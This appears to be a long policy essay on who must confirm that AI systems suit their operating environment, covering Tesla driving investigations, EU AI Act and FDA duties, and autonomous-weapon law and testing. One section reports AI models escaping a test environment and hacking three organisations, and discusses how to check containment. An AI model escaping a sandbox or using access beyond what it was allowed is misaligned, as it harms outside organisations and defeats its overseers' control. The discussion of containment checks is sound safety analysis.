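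In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas with the more advanced system that the company calls Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in poor visibility, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). In the fatal crash, in Arizona, a car driving in glare from a low sun hit a woman who had stopped to help at the scene of an earlier crash. The investigation has since grown to about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, with one death, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* by 试驾备忘录 (2026). That article is labelled as AI-generated, so its details deserve some caution.

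Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is also a Level 2 system in the cars under investigation, so under SAE's scheme the driver has to judge whether there is too much fog. NHTSA is nevertheless examining whether the car can detect poor visibility and respond to it. This makes sense, because a driver can see the fog but not how far the cameras can see through it. Low sun can also blind a camera while a driver with the visor down still has a good view of the road. Drivers can recognise a junction much more easily than they can judge how well the cameras see.

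According to the same AI-generated article, NHTSA has asked Tesla for an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". If the document exists and supports its title, it would be important evidence, since Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021. Musk has argued that conflicting readings from different sensors confuse the software and create more risk than a single type of sensor does. When sensors disagree, the software does have to determine which one is right, but the disagreement also shows that something is wrong. A car with only cameras has to detect that its images are poor from the images themselves.

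Other failures would not have been caught by any check of the surroundings. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas over traffic violations such as running red lights and changing into lanes for oncoming traffic. The agency was reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua. Traffic lights are an ordinary part of the environment, so a driver who had confirmed that the road and weather were suitable would have had no warning.

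Outsiders often cannot tell whether a crash happened outside the environment the system was built for. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reports that federal records listed one of the two systems as switched on in three deadly crashes. This does not establish that the system caused them, and partial redactions in the records make it harder for the public to learn what role it played.

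On 3 September 2026, Tesla began selling rides in Austin in a small number of Cybercabs, which have no driver, steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit to examine how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards, and whether it was right to treat some of them as inapplicable (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). For the Cybercab, Tesla cannot answer, as it did for Autopilot, that the driver decides which environment is acceptable. A passenger who sees fog ahead has no brake pedal, so the car's software or Tesla's staff must decide whether to stop.

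## Duties of suppliers and users of high-risk AI and medical devices

The EU's AI Act divides the duty to check a system's environment between the company that supplies the system (the "provider") and the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"). The provider must state what the system is for and how accurate it was in tests. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the results and stop using the system if it becomes dangerous. These duties cover only "high-risk" systems and do not apply before December 2027.

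Suppose a hospital in a town with many retirees buys a program that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from routine blood tests. The supplier trained and tested it at three city hospitals, where the average patient was 52. Here the average is 74. One of the program's main inputs is creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Frail old people have less muscle and produce less creatinine, so a reading that is normal for a man of 40 can be a sign of poor kidney function in a woman of 85.

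### Which systems the Act covers

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. AI is high-risk if it is a product that already has its own safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The kidney program would probably qualify, because EU law requires an outside assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. AI is also high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications or judging whether someone can repay a loan. Most AI is in neither group. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* repeats an estimate from the time of the original proposal that 85% of systems would face no requirements.

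The supplier's description can decide whether a component is high-risk. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, a component has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Components meant solely for convenience or efficiency don't count. A supplier might therefore describe a program that schedules ventilator maintenance as an efficiency tool, and the hospital would have no right under the Act to learn how the supplier had tested it.

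Cars and drones are on a separate list of products, to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The EU plans to write similar requirements into the laws for those products instead. The July amendments moved machinery to this list, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices there as well, so the seaside hospital's duties may come from medical device law instead of directly from the Act.

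The Act does not cover systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains this partly on the ground that public international law governs defence. Because the exemption applies only to systems used "exclusively" for these purposes, a company that sells drone software to an army is not thereby exempt when it sells the same software to a grid company. The Act also exempts scientific research, most pre-market testing, and people who use AI for purely private purposes.

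### When the duties begin

Under the original Act, the duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. On 19 November 2025 the Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would have tied the start to the availability of technical standards, with final deadlines in case the standards were late. Parliament and the member states kept the final deadlines and dropped the link to the standards. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original date.

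Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. A supplier that wants to prepare early therefore has no agreed European method for showing that its program is robust enough.

Older products get a longer exemption. If a supplier lawfully sells one copy of a system before the rules begin, it can continue selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The seaside hospital could buy the kidney program in 2029 and find that the Act's duties apply neither to the supplier nor to itself. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Whether a public hospital counts as a public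 authority may depend on how its country has organised it. (The Commission's list of frequently asked questions still gives older dates for products already on the market.)

In the meantime, the EU's 2017 medical device regulation applies. It already requires the manufacturer to state the device's intended purpose and limitations, but it contains no rules specifically for software that learns from data.

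### What the supplier must disclose

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to state the system's intended purpose and the accuracy that the supplier measured and users can expect. The instructions must also describe any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect this accuracy, and any circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

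The seaside hospital most needs to know the age of the patients in the supplier's data. Article 13 requires information about training and test data, and about the system's performance for particular groups of people, only "when appropriate". A supplier who believes that the program works equally well for all adults might leave both out. But the duty to describe foreseeable circumstances has no such qualification. Any kidney specialist could have told the supplier that creatinine is harder to interpret in frail patients, so the supplier could not easily defend itself by saying that it had never looked into the matter.

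Other weaknesses, such as a shortcut based on one city laboratory's rounding habits, may not be known or foreseeable. A single accuracy figure also can't be right for every customer. The original Epic sepsis model, for example, performed very differently even at hospitals in the same network.

### How robust the system must be

The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires suppliers to make high-risk systems "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether inside the system or in its environment. The systems must withstand attempts by outsiders to manipulate them, for instance with corrupted training data or inputs designed to cause a mistake.

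The Act comes closest to requiring an automatic environment check in *Recital 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which explains this article. It suggests mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it operates outside "certain predetermined boundaries". For example, the kidney program could withhold its prediction for patients over 80 and tell the doctor why. But the recital gives these mechanisms only as an example of what a supplier may do, and a recital does not create a duty by itself.

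Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions. The phrase "as resilient as possible" sets no minimum. Taken literally, it could require a supplier to keep adding safeguards indefinitely, though a court would presumably ask what was reasonable for the price and the danger. Article 15's rule against feedback loops, in which a system's outputs distort its later inputs, covers only systems that continue to learn after sale. It would not cover a fixed program whose alarms change what doctors order, as sepsis alarms may.

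### What the hospital must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. As the deployer, the hospital must take measures to ensure that its staff use the program according to the instructions. It must also monitor the program on the basis of those instructions and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

If the hospital has reason to think the program may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the supplier or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The Act's definition of risk comes from product safety law, where the danger has to exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. One missed patient would therefore not normally trigger this duty, because the supplier has already disclosed that the program misses some.

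A small hospital may take a long time to learn that it has reason to suspend use of the program. Suppose the instructions say the program catches 85% of kidney injuries, and the seaside hospital has five such cases a month. After four months, the program has caught 14 of 20, or 70%. A program that really catches 85% would catch 14 or fewer about 7% of the time by chance, so the hospital can't be sure that anything is wrong. If the program had caught 140 of 200, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but the hospital would need more than three years to see 200 cases. Six months of logs would cover only about 30.

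The hospital could get an answer sooner by running the program on its old records before any doctor relies on it. Three and a half years of records would contain about 210 cases. Somebody would have to confirm which of those patients had a kidney injury, and the hospital would have to give the program only the information doctors had at the time. Article 26 doesn't explicitly require such a test, but the supplier could recommend it in the instructions or make it a condition of use.

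### Input data outside the deployer's control

The rule on input data is the closest Article 26 comes to requiring deployers to compare actual conditions with the intended ones. Deployers must ensure that input data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, but only "to the extent the deployer exercises control" over the data.

The hospital clearly controls which wards use the program and which blood tests feed it. But suppose it sends its samples to an outside laboratory, which replaces its analyser. The new machine's creatinine readings are 10% lower, and the program begins to miss cases. The hospital can argue that it didn't control these data because it doesn't run the laboratory. A patient's lawyer could reply that the hospital chose the laboratory and could have required it by contract to report such changes. The supplier has its own duty to monitor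 products after sale, but it may have no way of knowing about the new analyser. The laboratory does know, but it has no duty under Article 26 unless it is also the supplier or the deployer.

The supplier can close much of this gap with one line in the instructions, such as "Compare 50 samples on both machines before changing the analyser." The hospital would then have to arrange the comparison under the instructions, whether or not it controlled the data. This works only for changes the supplier has thought of.

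A hospital with full control over its data can still satisfy the rule without discovering that its patients differ from those in the training data, because the rule requires the data to match the program's intended purpose, not its training data. If the stated purpose is to predict kidney injury in "adults in hospital", an 85-year-old fits that purpose even if the program was trained on younger patients. The grid company was in the same position when it flew in January, since its manual said the system could carry out inspections all year.

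### The nurse who sees the alarm

Article 26 applies to the hospital as the deployer. It places no duty on the nurse who receives the program's alarms, because she uses the program under the hospital's authority. Her duty to check comes from her employment, her profession's rules and national law. A self-employed doctor who buys the program for her own practice is a deployer, so the Act's duties apply to her directly.

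The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That authority should let a nurse ignore the program without a manager's permission when it is unsuitable for a patient. Another article requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, given how often experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions. The Act also sets no minimum for the number of staff or the time spent on each alarm.

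The July amendments relaxed a separate duty on training. The original Act required suppliers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding. The hospital would still have to meet the separate requirement that people who oversee high-risk systems be competent.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can take on all the supplier's duties by changing what it bought. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which this happens:

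- The deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the result is still high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

A hospital that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking emergency patients by urgency is an example of the third. The chatbot's developer may never have tested it on a medical question. The hospital would have to do what the kidney program's supplier does, including measuring accuracy, writing instructions and obtaining any legally required assessment. This seems right, since only the hospital knows the new purpose.

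The outcome is less clear if the kidney program's instructions limit it to adults and the children's ward starts using it. The hospital is breaking its duty to follow the instructions. But the program was already high-risk, so the third rule doesn't apply, and the Act defines a substantial modification as a change to the system itself. The hospital has changed only which patients the software is used on. A new purpose might still legally count as a change to the system, because the definition mentions changes to the purpose that the supplier's assessment covered.

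The second rule can also discourage a hospital from fixing a mismatch. If the seaside hospital's data team retrains the program on local patients, the predictions may improve, but the hospital may become the provider of a high-risk medical device. It can avoid this if the supplier planned for local retraining in its original assessment. Article 13 requires the instructions to list such planned changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, calls for clarity about when a modification makes a user the provider and how much the original supplier must then help.

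The July amendments partly answer the second question. The original supplier must give the new provider technical documentation and access for testing, and inform it about "known limitations and failure modes", whereas an ordinary deployer receives only the instructions for use. But the original supplier has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The chatbot's developer could put this prohibition in its terms of use, and a hospital that ignored it would have a provider's duties without a right to the developer's information.

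### American rules for medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly regulates the company that makes a device. It reviews the device for its intended use, which the agency infers from the label, the advertising and other evidence of what the company meant the device to do. To sell the kidney program for children as well as adults, the company generally has to return to the FDA with evidence.

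Congress has barred the FDA from interfering with a doctor's decision to use a legally marketed device for any condition in the normal care of a patient. An American doctor could use a program meant for adults on a child without breaking the FDA's rules, although a court might later find the decision negligent. In Europe, the AI Act will require the hospital to ensure that its staff follow the program's instructions. The American approach helps when a doctor has good reason to depart from the label, as often happens with children because few companies test devices on them. It gives less protection when the doctor doesn't know that she is using the device outside the conditions it was tested in.

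The FDA traditionally expected a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed companies to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The FDA's guidance from December 2024 describes three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
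2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the supplier can make those changes, which may differ between hospitals, without a new submission. The kidney program's supplier could propose to adjust the alarm threshold at each new site using at least 200 local cases, and to release the adjusted version only if it catches 80% of them. The supplier would then have to carry out an environment check as part of the product. But the plan can't cover every mismatch, because the supplier has to specify the changes and tests in advance, and the FDA expects the device to keep its intended use.

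The FDA's advice on monitoring is less binding. In 2021 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles include using test data that represent the intended patients, giving users clear information about the training data and known limitations, and monitoring models in use. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on how companies should describe their data and plan such monitoring. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance for hospitals in September 2025. It recommends asking suppliers how they tested a tool and monitoring the tool after installation.

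The hospital's firm duty under the FDA's rules comes after an injury. It must report to the manufacturer any death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to, normally within ten working days, and it must also report deaths to the FDA. These reports are of limited use for detecting a mismatch between a device and its setting. When the kidney program misses a patient, staff will see in the record that someone became ill, but they may not suspect the software.

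Some medical software isn't legally a device. A 2016 law excludes certain programs that advise health professionals, provided they don't analyse medical images and the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. A hospital that buys such a program can't assume the FDA has examined the tests, so it has more reason to run its own.

### Tests that were supposed to be closed

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had got out of a test and hacked three organisations, and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents the week before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Such a test is safe for outsiders only if the environment is closed, meaning the software agent has no route to anyone else's computers.

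The company that runs such a test is usually the developer, the deployer and the operator's employer at once, so it can't say that a supplier withheld the manual. The three organisations could not have checked the test environment and presumably didn't know it existed. If an outside firm builds the environment, that firm knows the network connections while the developer knows what the model can do, so they need to agree beforehand which of them will confirm that the environment is closed.

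An engineer can do part of this check before the test by trying to reach an outside address from within the environment and listing every account the agent can use. This won't reveal a software flaw that only the agent finds, so someone also has to watch the test and be able to cut the connection. The agent can't do the check well itself, because a good simulation of the internet is supposed to look like the real one.

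It is unclear whether the AI Act required anyone to check that the environment was closed. The Act's exemption for testing arguably covers such tests. That exemption applies only before a system or model reaches the market, so the argument would be weaker for a model that customers already use. The Act also withholds the exemption from tests in real-world conditions, but it seems to define these as tests that a company deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation. If a test counts as closed because the company intended it to be, the company could keep the exemption without ever confirming that the environment was closed.

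## Duties of states, commanders and operators of autonomous weapons

The AI Act leaves purely military systems to international law. The relevant branch is international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its main treaties do not mention autonomous weapons, but two rules in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, affect who must confirm that such a weapon suits the place where an army uses it.

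### Articles 36 and 57

Article 36 requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. According to the Red Cross commentary on the protocol, the state must consider the normal use it expects at the time of the review, but not every possible misuse. A state that reviewed a weapon for desert warfare may therefore never have considered what the weapon would do in a city. Article 36 doesn't require the state to publish the result of its review.

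Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. With an autonomous weapon, they can do little to cancel or suspend an attack after launch unless somebody can still communicate with the weapon.

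The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Its Defense Department nevertheless requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons under its own policy.

### What a commander needs to know about the tests

Suppose an army buys a munition that circles over an area, looks for tanks and dives into the first one it recognises. When engineers tested it on a desert range, it mistook a civilian digger for a tank in 10 of 1,000 passes over diggers. A brigade commander now wants to send it over a farming plain where 60 tracked combine harvesters are working. If the error rate is still 1% and the errors are independent, the chance that the munition would mistake at least one harvester for a tank is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%.

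The commander can estimate the danger an artillery shell poses to the farmers from a map and the size of the blast. The danger from this munition depends on what the software classifies as a tank, and the tests are the main evidence about that. If nobody has told her where the tests took place, she can't judge whether the 1% error rate applies to harvesters. If the rate were 5%, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 95%. She would therefore have no usable estimate of the expected harm when deciding whether it is excessive.

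At UN talks in 2018, some governments argued that the operator should be assured that a weapon's characteristics are "appropriate to the environment in which it would be deployed". Brennan Deveraux quotes them in *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), a monograph he wrote for the research institute of the US Army War College.

The main objection concerns the meaning of "feasible", which governments generally take to be what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A commander whose soldiers are under fire may have five minutes, and the test report may be a classified document on another continent. Refusing to use the munition may not protect the farmers either. If her only other option is to fire 40 unguided shells at the same tanks, the munition might endanger fewer people, even with an unknown error rate.

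The pressure of battle is a good reason not to expect a commander to investigate how her weapon was tested. It does much less to excuse the army, which had years to print "tested in desert only, never near farm machinery" on a card and issue it with the weapon. She could read that card in a few seconds, so what is feasible for her depends largely on what others have prepared.

### Directive 3000.09

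The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons divides the work among many offices:

| Duty | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Test the weapon in realistic conditions | The military service developing it, to standards overseen by the Pentagon's research chief and its director of operational testing |
| Approve it before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
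| Approve it before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Ensure that a legal review takes place | The military service, with guidance from the Pentagon's general counsel |
| Monitor for changes that call for more tests | The service that owns the weapon, with the research chief and the testing director |
| Train and certify operators | The military service |
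| Use the weapon consistently with its design, testing and training | The combatant commander, who leads US forces in a region or for a particular function |
| Use it with "appropriate care" | Everyone who authorises, directs or operates it |

The rules on testing go further than those for cars in assuming that somebody will try to defeat the machine. Tests must provide sufficient confidence that the weapon works as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The directive counts jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield among the causes of failure. It also requires analysis of unanticipated behaviour by the weapon. If the enemy is known to put heaters in dummy tanks, a test on an empty range with unheated dummies would hardly meet the requirement for realistic conditions.

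The directive doesn't seem to require anyone to give commanders a list of the tested conditions. It relies on training and doctrine to ensure that they and their operators understand a weapon's limitations under realistic conditions. The result might be the card for the munition or a two-day course that never mentions harvesters.

A separate clause requires something close to an automatic environment check. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other "environmental and operational constraints" that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator. Software can enforce a time limit and a map boundary fairly easily if the clock and position are right. A constraint such as "no farm machinery nearby" is much harder to enforce, because the munition would have to recognise the machinery it tends to confuse with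 tanks.

#### When a weapon needs a new review

The senior officials' earlier approval no longer covers a weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved. The officials must then review the weapon before development and again before fielding. The directive does not define "substantially", so somebody has to decide whether, for example, a farming plain differs substantially from a desert.

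The wording also covers only "modified versions" and variants of approved weapons. If the Pentagon formally decides to prepare the munition for farmland, one could argue that the new purpose makes it a modified version, even if its software stays the same. A single commander who sends it over farmland has probably not changed its intended environment. Her decision comes under the rule that combatant commanders must use weapons consistently with their testing. For an unmodified weapon in a new place, this rule seems to be the directive's most direct requirement to compare the environment of use with the test environment, and it applies to someone who did not run the tests.

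Updating software quickly enough is another difficulty. Suppose the enemy's heated decoys start fooling the munition on Monday, and the brigade wants new software by Friday. The directive supports quick changes by requiring testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". But the service must also test later changes to ensure that critical safety features still work, and a substantial change sends the weapon back to the senior officials. An army that completes every step may receive its new software after the enemy has changed the decoys again. If it skips the tests, the new software may introduce a new fault, as apparently happened when Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after an update.

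#### Monitoring, exemptions and waivers

The directive states several times that certain offices must monitor whether changes in a weapon's design or surroundings require more testing. These offices are all some distance from the battlefield. The directive does not explicitly require the operator who notices the harvesters to report them, although other military rules may.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, don't need the senior review. Neither do certain supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause does not cover the separate requirements for testing and appropriate care, but it has no time limit.

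Outsiders can't tell how often officials use these provisions. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review. Human Rights Watch has urged the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit waivers, and notes that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. The Pentagon has an obvious reason for some secrecy, since a list of tested conditions would help an enemy find the untested ones, but that doesn't explain withholding the list from commanders.

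The Pentagon may also lack the staff for some of this work. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports findings by GAO, the congressional watchdog. The office in charge of the military's responsible-AI plan had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April. A council meant to guide the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The directive takes its definition of "robust" AI from that plan, and the senior reviewers must confirm that a weapon is consistent with the plan. These figures do not show that the military tested any particular weapon badly.

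### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered that the directive be updated by early September and reviewed annually. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the annual reviews put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. No revised version appears to have been public by early December, though the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it.

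The order came with a general policy of adopting AI faster. A week later, Senator Gallego wrote to the Secretary of Defense, worried that a revision might shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement. He asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the risks to American and allied personnel, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

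The memorandum requires "rigorous" testing, orders standard test methods to be developed within 120 days, and envisages an AI test range if money is available. It also defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The environment check would matter less for a weapon that fully met this definition. But engineers can test only some of the conditions outside the intended ones, so a commander would still need to know which ones they had tested.

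Another clause says agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, or disable or materially change it, without the government's knowledge and approval. The drone's manufacturer could have blocked take-off over snow, and Waymo tightened the weather limits for all its cars at once. A weapons supplier would need the government's consent to impose similar restrictions. This is understandable, because soldiers can't risk a weapon switching off in combat after a company changes its mind. But the supplier may be the first to learn that its system fails in certain conditions.

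Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic earlier in the year, in February and March, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon order in January had already called for a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. That phrase settles who may decide on a use, but a use can be lawful even if nobody has tested the model for it.

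The offices in the table may change too. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command that would begin work by October 2027. Its approved mission includes helping to "rapidly build and sustain" low-cost unmanned systems, and the plan gives it some powers like those of a military service. If the command both develops and uses weapons, it would be responsible for testing them and for using them consistently with the tests. Commanders could then get test results sooner, but the organisation responsible for finding a weapon's faults would also be under pressure to field it.

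### Deveraux's proposed checklist

Deveraux supports the use of autonomous weapons and considers the directive a clear guide to developing them, but he complains that it contains little about when, where and how to use them. The word "appropriate" appears in it nearly two dozen times, and he notes that a general instruction to act "with appropriate care" and within the law could apply to any weapon.

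He proposes guidance on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Operators would earn a formal qualification through coursework and evaluated simulator missions, under an organisation such as the Army's centre for artillery training. The guidance would also set which level of command may release a weapon. A division or joint task force might control weapons that work deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial ones. Investigations of mistaken attacks would be mandatory, and there might be a database of mishaps like the one for aviation safety.

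The restrictions include a checklist for the staff who plan a mission:

1. Set the flight paths, the areas where the weapon may attack, and how long it may operate without human contact.
2. Narrow the list of permitted targets to suit the particular weapon and the phase of the operation.
3. Identify the tactical reasons for using the weapon, such as poor communications, a lack of air support or an emergency.

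This is far more useful to a brigade than "appropriate care". For the munition over the plain, the staff would have to draw a boundary and choose a time limit, and they might notice the farms while doing so. But none of the three items requires them to compare the plain with the test range. The comparison could come up in the operators' training, where Deveraux wants people to learn a weapon's limitations. Adding an item that lists the differences between the two places would be safer.

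Deveraux mentions air-defence systems and tracked vehicles as examples of targets that are easy to distinguish from civilian ones. That may well be true of tracked vehicles in a desert, but it's a poor assumption on a plain with 60 tracked harvesters. He prefers to forbid particular actions and leave the rest to commanders, because a short list of permitted targets would make the weapons less useful. This approach works only if the commander knows which objects the software confuses.

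Deveraux also argues that a lawful planning process by trained and certified staff should count as sufficient human judgement for a launch. He quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who considers direct human control over every step of an attack impractical. Their view puts most of the human work before the launch. That suits operators who couldn't supervise the weapon after launch, but it makes planning mistakes harder to correct.

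### The UN expert group's text

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for about a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The *Rolling text* (2025) records the wording that the convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) had provisionally agreed on by 18 December 2025. The group was to continue its work in 2026 and report to a Review Conference in November, so later versions may differ. The December text has no legal force of its own, and under the group's rules no part of it is agreed until all of it is.

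Its most relevant provision would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects to the extent that IHL requires "in the circumstances of their use". The circumstances matter because the munition's effects may be predictable in the desert but unpredictable over the plain. A commander who knew nothing about the tests would struggle to show that she had anticipated those effects. But the prohibition depends on what IHL requires, so the argument about what is feasible would still apply.

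The text describes most of the practical measures as things states "should" do:

- Restrict the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself.
- Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.
- Prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for example by learning during use.
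- Test it, including in realistic simulations of the places where it will operate.
- Train operators and the chain of command in its capabilities and limitations "in the anticipated circumstances" of use.
- Take measures against automation bias.

Unlike better testing, limits on area and time help even when the commander doesn't know the error rate. If she confines the munition to a quarter of the plain that contains 15 harvesters, the chance that it mistakes at least one for a tank falls from 45% to 14% at an error rate of 1%, and from 95% to 54% at a rate of 5%. If she waits until the harvesters have left, the chance falls to zero. She can also choose an area that is itself a lawful target. Deveraux cites an American paper from 2018 that compared an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fired at the same complex. Such limits reduce the weapon's military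 value, because tanks can drive out of a small area.

The text's provision on repeat reviews is weaker than the American directive's. It would have states review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies and attacks targets, or its anticipated effects. Moving an unmodified weapon from the desert to the plain can change its effects just as much, but the provision does not explicitly cover such a move.

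### Control, judgement and the case for a treaty

The December text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The terms "judgement" and "control" come from a long disagreement. Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control", which Deveraux describes as human involvement throughout the process of an attack. The American directive uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", which he considers more permissive. In 2024 Russia objected that meaningful human control had no general relation to law and politicised the discussion.

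American officials have argued that control is the wrong thing to measure. An operator who must approve every strike has a great deal of control, but exercises hardly any judgement if he presses the button by reflex. Research on automation bias supports this point. The argument is less convincing as a reason to drop the word "control", since an operator who can't stop the weapon can't act on what he notices, however good his judgement. The commander of the munition would need judgement to recognise that the plain differs from the test range, and control to keep the munition away from the harvesters.

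More than 120 states support a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for one, wants it to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Supporters argue that under IHL's general rules, each army decides for itself whether it has anticipated a weapon's effects, often based on secret tests. A treaty could set common limits that outsiders could cite. Many supporters also object on moral grounds to letting a machine decide whom to kill, and doubt that software can judge who is a lawful target. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, quoted by Deveraux, says that such judgements depend on context, often "political context". But he accepts that the problem is smaller in some kinds of warfare, where machines could recognise surrender much more reliably.

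Opponents of a new treaty answer that IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever technology an army uses. They fear that a treaty written now would rest on poor definitions and might ban weapons that could hit military targets more accurately than existing ones. Some also expect their rivals to sign the treaty and ignore it, because an inspector can't easily tell from the outside whether a drone selects its own targets, and a software update could quickly change whether it does.

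The moral objection to autonomous weapons would remain even if operators always confirmed that a system was in the environment it was built for, because a perfectly tested machine would still be deciding whom to kill. Supporters and opponents of a treaty agree more about this check than their positions on the treaty suggest, since both accept testing, training and legal reviews. They disagree mainly about whether limits on place, time and targets should bind every army or be left to each army.

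### The Patriot losses of 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a useful test of these rules, although it predates the directive. American crews using the Patriot, the air-defence system whose clock error had contributed to the deaths at Dhahran in 1991, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three men.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and received no reply, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

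The board identified several contributing causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with too little practice at recognising false alarms. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

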